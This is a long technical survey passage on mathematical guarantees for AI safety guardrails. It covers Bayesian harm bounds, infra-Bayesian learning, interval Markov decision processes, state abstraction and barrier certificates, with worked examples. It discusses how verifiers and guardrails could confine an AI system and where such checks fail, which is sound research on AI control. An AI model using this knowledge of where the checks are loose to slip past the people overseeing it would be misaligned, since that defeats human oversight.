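An approximate version of the theorem holds over a limited period. Suppose the true theory is not listed, but a listed theory $\tau'$ gives every event in a run of observations a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior of $\tau'$, the chance that the guardrail drops $\tau'$ during the run is at most $\delta + \varepsilon$, because dropping it is an event in the run. While the guardrail keeps $\tau'$, its bound is too low by at most the difference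 between the true risk and the risk according to $\tau'$. But errors accumulate. If $\tau'$ is off by 0.0001 at each step, the upper limit on $\varepsilon$ is 1% after 100 observations and 100% after 10,000.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that such guarantees will improve as computers do, since more computation brings estimated posteriors closer to the exact ones. This would help with problems larger than the exploding bandit, which had few enough theories (1,024) to calculate the posterior exactly, but it would not supply a theory missing from the list. Bengio also acknowledges that a complete theory will usually be too large to work with, and suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

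### An agent smaller than its world

Appel and Kosoy (2025) start from partial explanations in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They argue that realizability is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would have an astronomical number of states and the world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it. Such an agent cannot run even one exact theory of the world, let alone compare many.

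Other agents cause a further problem. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play a game in which each shows heads or tails, and Alice wins if they match. Alice assumes that Bob always shows the same side, so she copies his last move. Bob makes the same assumption about her and shows the opposite of her last move. Neither of them always shows the same side, so each is using a strategy that the other has ruled out. Alice could add "Bob reacts to my last move" to her list of strategies Bob might use, but beating everything on the longer list takes a more complicated strategy, which may not be on that list either.

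*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) discusses the *grain of truth problem*, which is to find a natural and general class of strategies that contains its own successful learners. Researchers have made some progress using idealised devices called reflective oracles, but nobody has found such a class.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

A partial description can be true even when every complete description on the list is false. In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a supporter of their approach gave the example of a building chosen at random on Earth. Any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

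*Infra-Bayesianism* is a learning theory that uses hypotheses of this kind. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents it as a response to environments that an agent does not or cannot consider possible when it starts learning. In the simplest version, a hypothesis $h$ assigns each action $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over what happens next. Any distribution in the set may apply, and which one applies can change each time and depend on what the agent did before. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but describing how people behave requires a set of distributions.

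Merging states is one way to construct such a hypothesis. A model of the heater might record the temperature only to the nearest degree, and allow every next reading that could follow from any exact temperature that rounds to the current one. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an agent can use a coarse model like this and still have performance guarantees in the detailed model.

The agent judges each action by its worst case. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward when action $x$ has outcome $y$, the values of an action and of the whole hypothesis are

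$$v_h(x) = \min_{P \in h(x)} E_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad V_h = \max_x v_h(x).$$

Choosing the action with the best worst case is the *maximin* rule, or *minimax* for those who count losses instead of rewards. The agent doesn't know the true hypothesis $h^*$ at the start. *Regret* is how much less it earns while learning than the best policy would have earned. Kosoy and her co-authors compare it with somebody who knows $h^*$ but not what the environment will choose within it. Over $T$ rounds,

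$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right].$$

This benchmark is easy to meet. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one arm of a bandit pays £1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An adversary may reset both probabilities each round. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so a maximin agent always picks the second arm. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the agent earns 30p a round less on average than it would from the first arm, but its regret by the formula above is zero.

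Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark because stricter ones cannot always be met. In some environments of this kind, every learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Their benchmark can still become stricter when several hypotheses are true at once, because an agent with low regret on all of them must earn about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees.

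Infra-Bayesianism also changes how an agent learns from a report, to avoid the trouble that dilation causes. Recall the fair coin and the second coin of unknown bias $\beta$. Suppose a bet wins £1.50 if the fair coin lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails, so it is worth 25p on average. After hearing whether the coins match, a cautious agent with ordinary updating thinks heads might have probability 0, and refuses the bet either way. The infra-Bayesian rule adds the expected profit from the report that did *not* come. If the agent plans to accept the bet after either report, the two parts always add up to 25p:

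$$\frac{1.5\beta - (1-\beta)}{2} + \frac{1.5(1-\beta) - \beta}{2} = 0.25.$$

Refusing after a match would leave only the second part, which is −50p when $\beta = 1$. The agent therefore accepts, as it would have planned before the report.

### Regret bounds and computing time

The usual goal is regret that grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so that four times as many rounds halve the average regret. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) achieved this for a large class of bandits with credal sets. Appel and Kosoy tightened the bound, replacing a factor of $Z^2$ with $Z$, where $Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. They also proved a bound for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, under a limit on the expected reward in an episode. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most proportional to

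$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}.$$

The best earlier bound for this problem grew as $T^{2/3}$, which means that halving the average regret took eight times as many episodes.

Neither of Appel and Kosoy's bounds comes with an efficient algorithm. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak published a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case, with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. In their setting, actions and outcomes are points in balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions barely touch the ball.

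In outline, the algorithm stores what it has learned as an ellipsoid. It gives little weight to outcomes far from the ellipsoid, chooses the action that then looks best, and repeats it. If the average result is too far outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Until then, the action yields almost as much reward as the true hypothesis guarantees. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the agent can tolerate a large loss each time. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of $T^{2/3}$ and credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving it to $\sqrt{T}$. This fits Omohundro's expectation that AI systems would speed up theorem proving.

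Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Finding the best action is then hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

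### A robot and a sprinkler

The two approaches differ most clearly when the true theory is missing. Suppose a garden robot may leave its shed at noon, when a sprinkler sometimes runs. It can see the sprinkler from the shed every day. A Bayesian guardrail has two theories, one that the sprinkler runs with probability 0.2 and one that it runs with probability 0.8, and gives each a prior of 1/2. The true probability is 0.5.

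Bengio and colleagues analyse a coin of this kind in an appendix. The posterior swings back and forth between the two theories forever. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the guardrail drops the higher theory once dry days outnumber wet ones by four, because its posterior is then 1/257. This has a 1 in 16 chance of happening in the first four days and is certain to happen eventually. The guardrail then estimates the risk of a soaking at 20% when it is really 50%. If one of the two theories had been true, the chance of ever underestimating the risk would have been at most about 2%.

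An infra-Bayesian agent might consider the hypotheses "the probability is never above 0.3" and "anything can happen". The second is true whatever the sprinkler does, even if its timer follows a rule nobody thought of. If a dry trip is worth 1, a soaking −2 and staying in 0, then going out is worth at least 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average under the first hypothesis. Under the second, the best guarantee is 0, from staying in. At the true probability of 0.5, each trip loses 0.5 on average, so an agent with low regret must eventually stay in on most days.

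Low regret doesn't protect the robot on any particular day. A regret limit of 100 over 10,000 days would still allow 200 trips and about 100 soakings. If one soaking destroyed the robot, soaking would be a trap, and this kind of guarantee would be useless. Bengio's second theorem is more useful for safety because it bounds the risk of each trip separately when its premise holds.

Adding 0.5 to the Bayesian list would fix it in this example, but not if the probability changed from day to day by a rule that isn't on the list. An infra-Bayesian list would also fail if it contained only the ranges 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9, because the true probability would be outside both. Including the hypothesis that anything can happen avoids this problem, but an agent that believed only that hypothesis would never leave the shed.

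### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first program to put infra-Bayesian learning into practice, for small problems without states. In their main test, an agent chose between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which, but not to whether the world was risky, and prepared for the worse case. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky. The table gives results for the Bayesian agent that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

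| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, it lost about as much as possible, because it learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided that arm.

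The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a trap that goes off in 1% of pulls. With those numbers, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher reward would avoid that arm once it assigned the risky world a probability of just over 4%, so the Bayesian failure depends on a very confident prior. Both kinds of agent also had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment tested the effect of a wrong prior but not of leaving out the true hypothesis.

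The bandit whose two arms have reward probabilities in the ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8 gives similarly limited support. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the second arm and loses at most 0.3 a round compared with someone who knows the probabilities, while a Bayesian agent that chooses the first arm can lose 0.5. But Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors concentrated on single points, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

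They also tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy. One box always holds £1, and another holds £10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the first box. Leaving the first box is best when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent consistently chose the best policy. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment does not react to the agent's policy, which is false when people or other AI systems anticipate that policy. In this test, though, the agent knew the rules and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

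### Whether anyone can build the model

In the forum discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, a sceptic argued that building an interpretable infra-Bayesian model that predicts the world as well as the AI system it is meant to check is "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. His main argument is that caution can't make up for missing knowledge. If an AI system writes a program that may contain an undiscovered security hole, a model that can't distinguish it from a safe program has to allow for a hole in both, and a guardrail that relied on the model would never let any code run. Telling the two programs apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

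The supporter who gave the building example replied that the model needs to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI system might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users. With a detailed model of the human body, people could check whether a drug is poisonous even if the model leaves out much of what the AI system that designed the drug has learned.

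The sceptic answered that the variables relevant to safety can depend on almost anything else, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. He also pointed out that existing tools already handle bridges and protocols. A new world model is worth building only if it can check something those tools can't.

That is a fair test, and no example in the discussion clearly passes it. The drug comes closest, but it needs the model of the body that Dickson considers out of reach. The supporter has a stronger case with specifications such as "the AI never communicates outside this trusted channel". A model can describe the channel accurately while leaving open nearly everything the system might compute, just as the lock on the DNA synthesiser works without any virology. But whether a specification such as "this program has no security hole" holds depends on the details that a coarse model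 leaves open.

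## Computing failure probabilities step by step

The heater's yearly risk was a simple sum, because a single weld failure was enough to cause the accident. Many machines fail in stages. For example, a pump runs hot, and then either somebody repairs it or it seizes. If engineers know the hourly probability of each step only as a range, they need a way to turn those ranges into a range for the probability of failure over a whole shift.

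### Playing against an opponent

The usual model for this is the *interval Markov decision process*, which Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean described in 2000 under the name "bounded-parameter". It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state $s$, action $a$ and next state $t$, it gives a lower limit $l_{s,a}(t)$ and an upper limit $u_{s,a}(t)$ on the probability of moving to $t$. The distributions that respect these limits form a credal set:

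$$\Gamma_{s,a} = \Big\{\gamma : l_{s,a}(t) \le \gamma(t) \le u_{s,a}(t) \text{ for every } t,\ \sum_t \gamma(t) = 1\Big\}.$$

"Markov" means that the limits depend only on the current state and action, however the system got there.

To find the worst case, imagine an opponent who sees the state and the action at each step and then picks any distribution in $\Gamma_{s,a}$. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of failure within $k$ steps that the opponent can force from state $s$ when the controller plays as well as possible. A failed state always has the value 1. Every other state starts at $V_0(s) = 0$, and then

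$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a} \max_{\gamma \in \Gamma_{s,a}} \sum_t \gamma(t)\, V_k(t).$$

This is *robust value iteration*. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives the reverse version, in which a controller has to reach a goal and an opponent tries to prevent it.

A simple algorithm computes the opponent's best choice. It sorts the next states from most to least dangerous and gives each its lower limit of probability. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and moving to the next whenever a state reaches its upper limit.

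### Three hours with one machine

For example, a machine might be Normal, Degraded or Failed. Each hour a Normal machine becomes Degraded with probability between 0.01 and 0.02. A Degraded machine returns to Normal with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, fails with probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and otherwise stays Degraded. A Failed machine stays Failed. This example has no actions to choose between, so we only need to take the maximum over the opponent's choices.

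With one hour left, a Normal machine cannot fail, because it has to degrade first. A Degraded one fails with probability at most 0.01:

$$V_1(N) = 0, \qquad V_1(D) = 0.01.$$

With two hours left, the opponent makes a Normal machine degrade as often as possible. For a Degraded machine, the opponent sets the failure probability to 0.01 and the repair probability to 0.7, which leaves 0.29 for staying Degraded:

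$$V_2(N) = 0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002,$$

$$V_2(D) = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 + 0.29 \times 0.01 = 0.0129.$$

With three hours left, the upper bound for a Normal machine is

$$V_3(N) = 0.98 \times 0.0002 + 0.02 \times 0.0129 = 0.000454.$$

For the lower bound, the opponent becomes a helper who makes failure as unlikely as possible. The machine then degrades with probability 0.01, fails with probability 0.001 and returns to Normal with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.099 for staying Degraded. Writing $W$ for these values,

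$$W_1(N) = 0, \qquad W_1(D) = 0.001,$$

$$W_2(N) = 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001,$$

$$W_2(D) = 0.001 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.099 \times 0.001 = 0.001099,$$

$$W_3(N) = 0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.001099 \approx 0.000021.$$

We can check the upper figure by adding the probabilities of the only three routes to failure within three hours. The machine can degrade in the first hour and fail in the second (0.0002), stay Normal for an hour and then degrade and fail over the next two (0.000196), or degrade, stay Degraded for an hour and then fail (0.000058). The total is 0.000454.

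The upper bound is about 22 times the lower one. The range for failure contributes a factor of 10 and the range for degradation a factor of 2, so better data on repairs would hardly narrow the result. The opponent chose the same probabilities every hour, and a real machine with those constant probabilities would fail with probability exactly 0.000454, so lowering the bound would require new evidence. If the limit for a three-hour shift is 0.0005, the machine passes with a margin of 0.000046. It would still be certain to fail eventually if it ran forever.

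It would be careless to treat "stays Degraded" as a separate range from 0.09 to 0.299 and use the top of every range at once. That gives 0.000458, which is still a valid upper bound, but the probabilities out of each state now add up to more than 1, so the bound would exceed 1 over enough hours.

Suppose the operator can also run a Degraded machine at half load, with the same repair range but a failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.02. Robust value iteration chooses full load because it compares worst cases, and 0.01 is better than 0.02. Half load may be much safer, but nobody has tested it enough to show that, and a few more tests could reverse the decision.

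### A programming language for unknown probabilities

Such a model is tedious to write out by hand when it has many unknown probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents IMP, a small language for writing these models, built inside the programming language Haskell. Its programs combine ordinary coin flips, which have a stated probability, with *Knightian* flips, whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Another command restricts the unknown probability to a range such as 0.6 to 0.9.

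The programmer gives every Knightian flip a name. Flips on different branches share one unknown probability if they have the same name. Otherwise, their probabilities can vary separately. In one example, a fair coin decides between two branches. A Knightian flip then picks red or green on one branch, and red or blue on the other. If both flips have the same name, green and blue are always equally likely. With different names, green can have probability 1/2 while blue has probability 0. The compiler rejects a program that uses one name twice along a single path, because it would be unclear whether the programmer wanted the same result again or a new flip with the same bias.

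Another example is a robot crossing a road in two moves, each of which succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Checking the four combinations of the lowest and highest values shows that the robot reaches the far side with probability between 0.36 and 0.81, and ends in the middle of the road with probability between 0.18 and 0.48.

Liell-Cock and Staton offer this as an encoding of an interval Markov decision process, but the opponent in robust value iteration has more freedom. That opponent sees where the robot is before choosing the second probability. They can pick 0.9 if it is still at the kerb and 0.6 if it is already in the middle, which raises the highest probability of ending in the middle to

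$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.60.$$

If the robot's second move is equally reliable wherever it stands, 0.48 is correct and 0.60 is too cautious. If the surface might be worse in the middle of the road, only 0.60 is safe.

IMP translates each program into a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph of yes-or-no branches, and leaves the Knightian probabilities blank. It can then compute exact bounds by trying both extremes of every Knightian flip, which takes $2^k$ runs for $k$ flips. With separate names for each hour, the three-state machine has three unknowns an hour, so three hours take 512 runs and a day would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Robust value iteration covers a day in 24 rounds, because the opponent's choice in one state never restricts the choice in another. Liell-Cock and Staton write that exponential growth is unavoidable in general when exact bounds are required.

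They also provide two faster methods. Gradient search gradually adjusts the unknown probabilities towards the worst case, but it may stop too early, so its answer is not a guaranteed bound. On a version of Ellsberg's urn with more colours, it was accurate for up to nine colours. Interval arithmetic needs only one pass and always gives a valid bound, but like the careless calculation above, it does not account for the fact that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" must add up to 1. In one of their examples, it returns a range from −5 to 5 for a quantity that is always 0.

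### Dividing space into cells

The position of a drone can take infinitely many values, so no finite list of states contains them all. Engineers get round this by dividing the state space into cells and treating each cell as one state. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two versions of the method. One assigns a single probability to each move between cells, and the other assigns a range. The range is necessary for an exact guarantee because different points in a cell have different chances of reaching the next one. Let $T(t \mid x, a)$ be the probability of landing in cell $t$ from the exact point $x$ under action $a$. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, define the allowed distributions from cell $s$ by

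$$\min_{x \in s} T(t \mid x, a) \;\le\; \gamma(t) \;\le\; \max_{x \in s} T(t \mid x, a).$$

The result of robust value iteration on the cells then encloses the true probability in the original model. To prove this for the upper bound, fix a controller that takes the same action everywhere in a cell, and drop $a$ from the notation. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability of failure within $k$ steps from point $x$, and let $U_k(s)$ be the computed bound for the cell containing $x$. Count a cell as failed if any point in it is a failure. Then $p_0(x) \le U_0(s)$ everywhere. If the bound holds for $k$ steps, then for any point that has not already failed,

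$$p_{k+1}(x) = \int p_k(y)\, T(dy \mid x) \le \sum_t T(t \mid x)\, U_k(t) \le \max_{\gamma \in \Gamma_s} \sum_t \gamma(t)\, U_k(t) = U_{k+1}(s).$$

The first inequality replaces the risk at each landing point with the bound for its cell. The second holds because the real landing probabilities from $x$ are among the opponent's options. The same argument with minimums gives the lower bound, if a cell counts as failed only when every point in it is a failure. The calculation is finite but covers all of the infinitely many starting points. Mathiesen and colleagues prove a theorem of this type, as do Gracia and Lahijanian.

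The tightness of the bound depends on the size of the cells. Suppose a drone hovers 1.9 metres from a wall. Each second, a gust moves it anywhere from 1 metre towards the wall to 1 metre away from it, with all values in that range equally likely. The exact probability that the drone hits the wall within two seconds is 0.00125.

| Width of each cell | Upper bound on a crash within two seconds |
|---|---|
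| 1 m | 0.25 |
| 0.5 m | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 m | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 m | 0.001375 |

With 1-metre cells, the drone starts in the cell from 1 to 2 metres from the wall. From the nearest point in that cell, exactly 1 metre away, half of all gusts carry the drone into the cell next to the wall. That next cell includes points almost touching the wall, from which half of all gusts cause a crash. The bound on the crash probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 200 times the true probability. The calculation in effect assumes that the drone is at the worst point in its cell before every gust, and smaller cells reduce the error this causes.

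Accurate bounds require a lot of memory even in two dimensions. In a car-parking problem, Mathiesen and colleagues increased the number of cells from 2,500 to 360,000. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds fell from 0.0204 to 0.0014, while the memory needed rose from 36 megabytes to 59 gigabytes.

### Why the number of cells explodes

Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by $2^n$ in $n$ dimensions. Describing how a drone moves through a room takes at least three numbers for position and three for velocity. Dividing each of these six axes into 100 parts gives $10^{12}$ cells. An ordinary interval model stores two limits for every pair of cells, or $2 \times 10^{24}$ numbers for each action.

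Better-shaped cells might seem to be the answer. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, prove a limit on how much they can help, using the mathematics of data compression. Let $D$ be the average squared distance between the real trajectories and those of a model with $N$ cells. Whatever the shape of the cells,

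$$D \ge C\, N^{-2/n},$$

where $C$ depends on the system. Halving the typical error divides $D$ by four, so the smallest number of cells that the inequality permits grows by a factor of $2^n$.

The theorem covers systems without randomness or control inputs, and it measures accuracy averaged over the whole state space. A safety claim may need much less accuracy in some regions than in others. For a drone in a large hall, the cells can be coarse in the middle as long as they are fine near the walls. A particular claim may therefore have a small proof even if an accurate model of the whole state space would be enormous.

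### A flop rather than a foom

David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme, defended this kind of calculation in an online discussion of his plans. Another participant doubted that model checking, the automated analysis of all of a model's behaviour, was feasible even in principle for a world model detailed enough to be useful. Existing tools build a finite model by querying a neural network state by state. An engineer who can't query every state can either stop early and miss some combinations of state and action, or merge states, which makes the result depend on how well they are merged. The participant knew of research on learning how to merge states, but had not seen anyone combine it with formal verification.

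Dalrymple agreed that merging was unavoidable, that AI systems would probably learn most of it, and that tighter bounds would take more computing time. But he thought a finite computation could produce sound bounds for an uncountable model (one with a continuum of states). If a bound is too loose to justify confidence in the AI system, the system stays confined, and the project is "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a disappointment rather than a runaway AI.

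The proof above supports his claim about soundness. Merging states badly makes the bound loose but not wrong, provided the ranges contain every point's probabilities.

His claim about loose bounds also assumes that somebody will keep the system contained, much as ARIA once assumed that companies might hold back their riskiest models. If a verifier rejects nearly everything, including safe systems, a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to stop using it. Loose bounds are then harmless only if the developer doesn't deploy the system anyway.

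Dalrymple did not expect existing model checkers to scale well. He wanted AI systems to search for certificates, which are objects that a simple program can check, and to use many kinds of argument besides dividing the state space into cells. That would require a way to build world models from components, which he considered the hard part of the problem.

### The size of systems that current tools handle

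The table below shows results from recent experiments with these methods. Gracia and Lahijanian ran the tests on the wheeled robots and the heated rooms, and Mathiesen and colleagues ran the rest on a supercomputer node. The gap is the average difference between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success.

| System | Dimensions | Cells | Run time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 2 | 5,626 | 19 minutes | 0.048 |
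| Wheeled robot with friction | 3 | 27,001 | 13 minutes | 0.497 |
| Four heated rooms | 4 | 20,737 | 2 minutes | 0.150 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 192,000 | 13 minutes | 0.763 |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 6 minutes | 0.042 |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 3.9 hours | 0.048 |

The results for six and seven dimensions are impressive, but they use only eight divisions per axis, the equations are linear, there are no actions to choose, and the bounds cover ten steps. The cart is closer to modern AI because a neural network describes how it moves, but its average guaranteed probability of success was 0.4%, even with only four dimensions. Even the gap of 0.042 is 42 times the heater's limit of 0.001, so none of these results would settle whether a machine fails less than once in a thousand runs.

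A loose bound may be a poor measure of how well a system works. With a coarser description of the noise, Gracia and Lahijanian's three-dimensional robot reached its goal in 87% of simulations, but the interval model guaranteed only 5%. They tightened the bound by removing some of the opponent's unrealistic options. Suppose the noise falls into one of five equally likely ranges, and each range sends the system to one of two neighbouring cells out of six. An interval model records only the lowest and highest probability of reaching each cell, so its opponent can put all the probability on the first three cells, although one of the five noise ranges always leads to the fifth or sixth. The same problem arises with Ellsberg's urn if we record only the separate ranges for blue and yellow.

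Gracia and Lahijanian's model fixes the probability of each noise range and lets the opponent choose only where the system lands within it. If noise range $c$ has probability $P(c)$ and can lead to the cells in $q_c$, the worst-case probability of success is

$$\sum_c P(c) \min_{t \in q_c} V_k(t).$$

This method is provably never looser than the interval model with the same cells. For the three-dimensional robot, it raised the guarantee from 5% to 41%, and a finer description of the noise raised it to 71%. For the four heated rooms, it reduced the gap from 0.150 to 0.021, but the run time increased from about two minutes to seven.

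Mathiesen and colleagues save memory differently, by storing the ranges for each coordinate separately and multiplying them when needed. The seven-dimensional system then takes 2.3 gigabytes instead of an estimated 70 terabytes. The drone with 100 divisions on each of six axes would still need about $10^{15}$ numbers for each action. The method also requires the noise in different coordinates to be independent, at least within each part of a mixture of bell curves. A gust that pushes a drone both sideways and down may break this assumption.

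Wooding and Lavaei (2024) report using *IMPaCT*, an earlier tool that spreads the work over many processors, on a 14-dimensional system. The size of the problem also depends on how many divisions each axis has. With two divisions per axis, 14 dimensions would give only 16,384 cells.

### Learning the ranges from data

These calculations start from known equations of motion. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) instead learn the ranges from recorded moves. They assume that the noise is independent across coordinates, and that they know a limit on how far apart two nearby starting points can end up under the same noise.

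If the same gust hits the drone at either of two starting points 5 centimetres apart, the landing points are also 5 centimetres apart. Suppose the drone starts at 1.95 metres, in the middle of a 10-centimetre cell, and lands at 0.97. From any other point in the cell, the same gust would have carried it to somewhere between 0.92 and 1.02. This interval overlaps two landing cells, so the sample counts towards the upper limit of both. It counts towards the lower limit of neither, because the whole interval would have to fit inside one cell. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar procedure and notes that the widened intervals can include moves that never occurred in the data.

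Nazeri and colleagues turn the counts into confidence limits, and prove that with 95% confidence all the ranges are correct at once. Their largest test used a robot moving on a plane, with four dimensions, 810,000 cells and nine actions. With 1,000 samples for each cell and action, they could guarantee a 50% probability that it reached its goal. With 25,000 samples, the guarantee rose to 87%. Building the model took 2.3 hours on a personal computer, not counting the value iteration, while an earlier method ran out of memory.

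This was easy for the computer, but collecting the data would be much harder outside a simulator. Sampling every action in every cell requires about 180 billion moves, which would take a real robot 5,800 years at one move per second.

Requiring all the limits to hold at once also weakens each of them. The robot's model has about 1.75 billion limits, so each can have only about a one in 35 billion chance of being wrong. For a landing place that never appears in $n$ samples, the rule of three's bound of $3/n$ then becomes about $24/n$. With 25,000 samples, the bound is roughly 0.001 per step, and a bound of one in a million would take 24 million samples for each cell and action. Engineers who know the equations of motion and lack only the distribution of the noise need far less data, because a noise sample from one cell is valid in all the others.

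## Certificates that bound where a system can go

The number of cells needed to describe a drone's movements grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some proofs avoid listing states by using a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to every state, and showing that no step can raise that number, or at least that no step raises it on average. Finding a certificate can be hard, but checking it only requires looking at single steps, and the result applies to trajectories of any length.

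### A weight that stays within 10 centimetres

The simplest certificates are *invariants*, quantities or properties that no step can change. For example, the proof about the water heater relied on the fact that water at or below 62°C stays there. The energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$ of Omohundro's weight on a frictionless spring is another invariant.

Suppose the weight is 1 kilogram, the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, and someone releases the weight 10 centimetres from its resting point. The energy stays at 0.5 joules, so the weight never gets more than 10 centimetres from the resting point. Omohundro points out that such limits hold arbitrarily far into the future. A simulation has to stop eventually, and its errors can build up before then. Harvey Mudd College's *Symplectic Integrators* uses the same oscillator to show why a common family of numerical solvers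 is poorly suited to very long runs.

With friction of strength $r$ and an outside force $F$, the energy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \dot{x}\,(m\ddot{x} + kx) = F\dot{x} - r\dot{x}^2.$$

With friction alone, the 10-centimetre limit still holds. Zimmer (2024), in *Constants of Motion for Conserved and Non-conserved Dynamics*, found quantities that stay constant even with friction, but a safety proof only needs a quantity that never rises.

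A push adds energy whenever it acts in the direction of motion. If the force never exceeds 1 newton, the equation implies that the limit on the weight's distance grows by at most 10 centimetres a second, so it is at most 60 centimetres after five seconds. This is fairly close to the truth, since always pushing in the direction of motion can widen the swing by about 6 centimetres a second. Friction eventually stops the growth. According to LinkedEarth's *Pendulums and Damped Spring*, a spring with friction and a regular push settles into a steady swing. But with light friction ($r = 0.1$), a regular push that peaks at 1 newton can still produce a swing of a metre. The proof gives no limit on the distance unless the force of the push is limited.

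### A function that falls on average

In a system with random steps, there may be no useful quantity that never rises, but there may be one that never rises *on average*. A *barrier certificate* for such a system is a function $V$ on states with three properties:

$$V(s) \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad V(s) \ge 1 \text{ if } s \text{ is unsafe}, \qquad E[V(s') \mid s] \le V(s) \text{ if } s \text{ is safe},$$

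where $s'$ is the next state. Mathematicians call a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value a *supermartingale*, so these functions are also known as supermartingale certificates. If the system starts at $s_0$, then

$$P(\text{the system ever reaches an unsafe state}) \le V(s_0).$$

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Bengio and colleagues used for their guardrail. We can derive the bound by following the system for $T$ steps and freezing it if it reaches an unsafe state. The expected value of $V$ cannot rise at any step, so after $T$ steps it is at most $V(s_0)$. $V$ is then at least 1 on every frozen trajectory and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least the probability that the system has frozen. That probability is therefore at most $V(s_0)$. The bound does not depend on $T$, so it holds however long the system runs.

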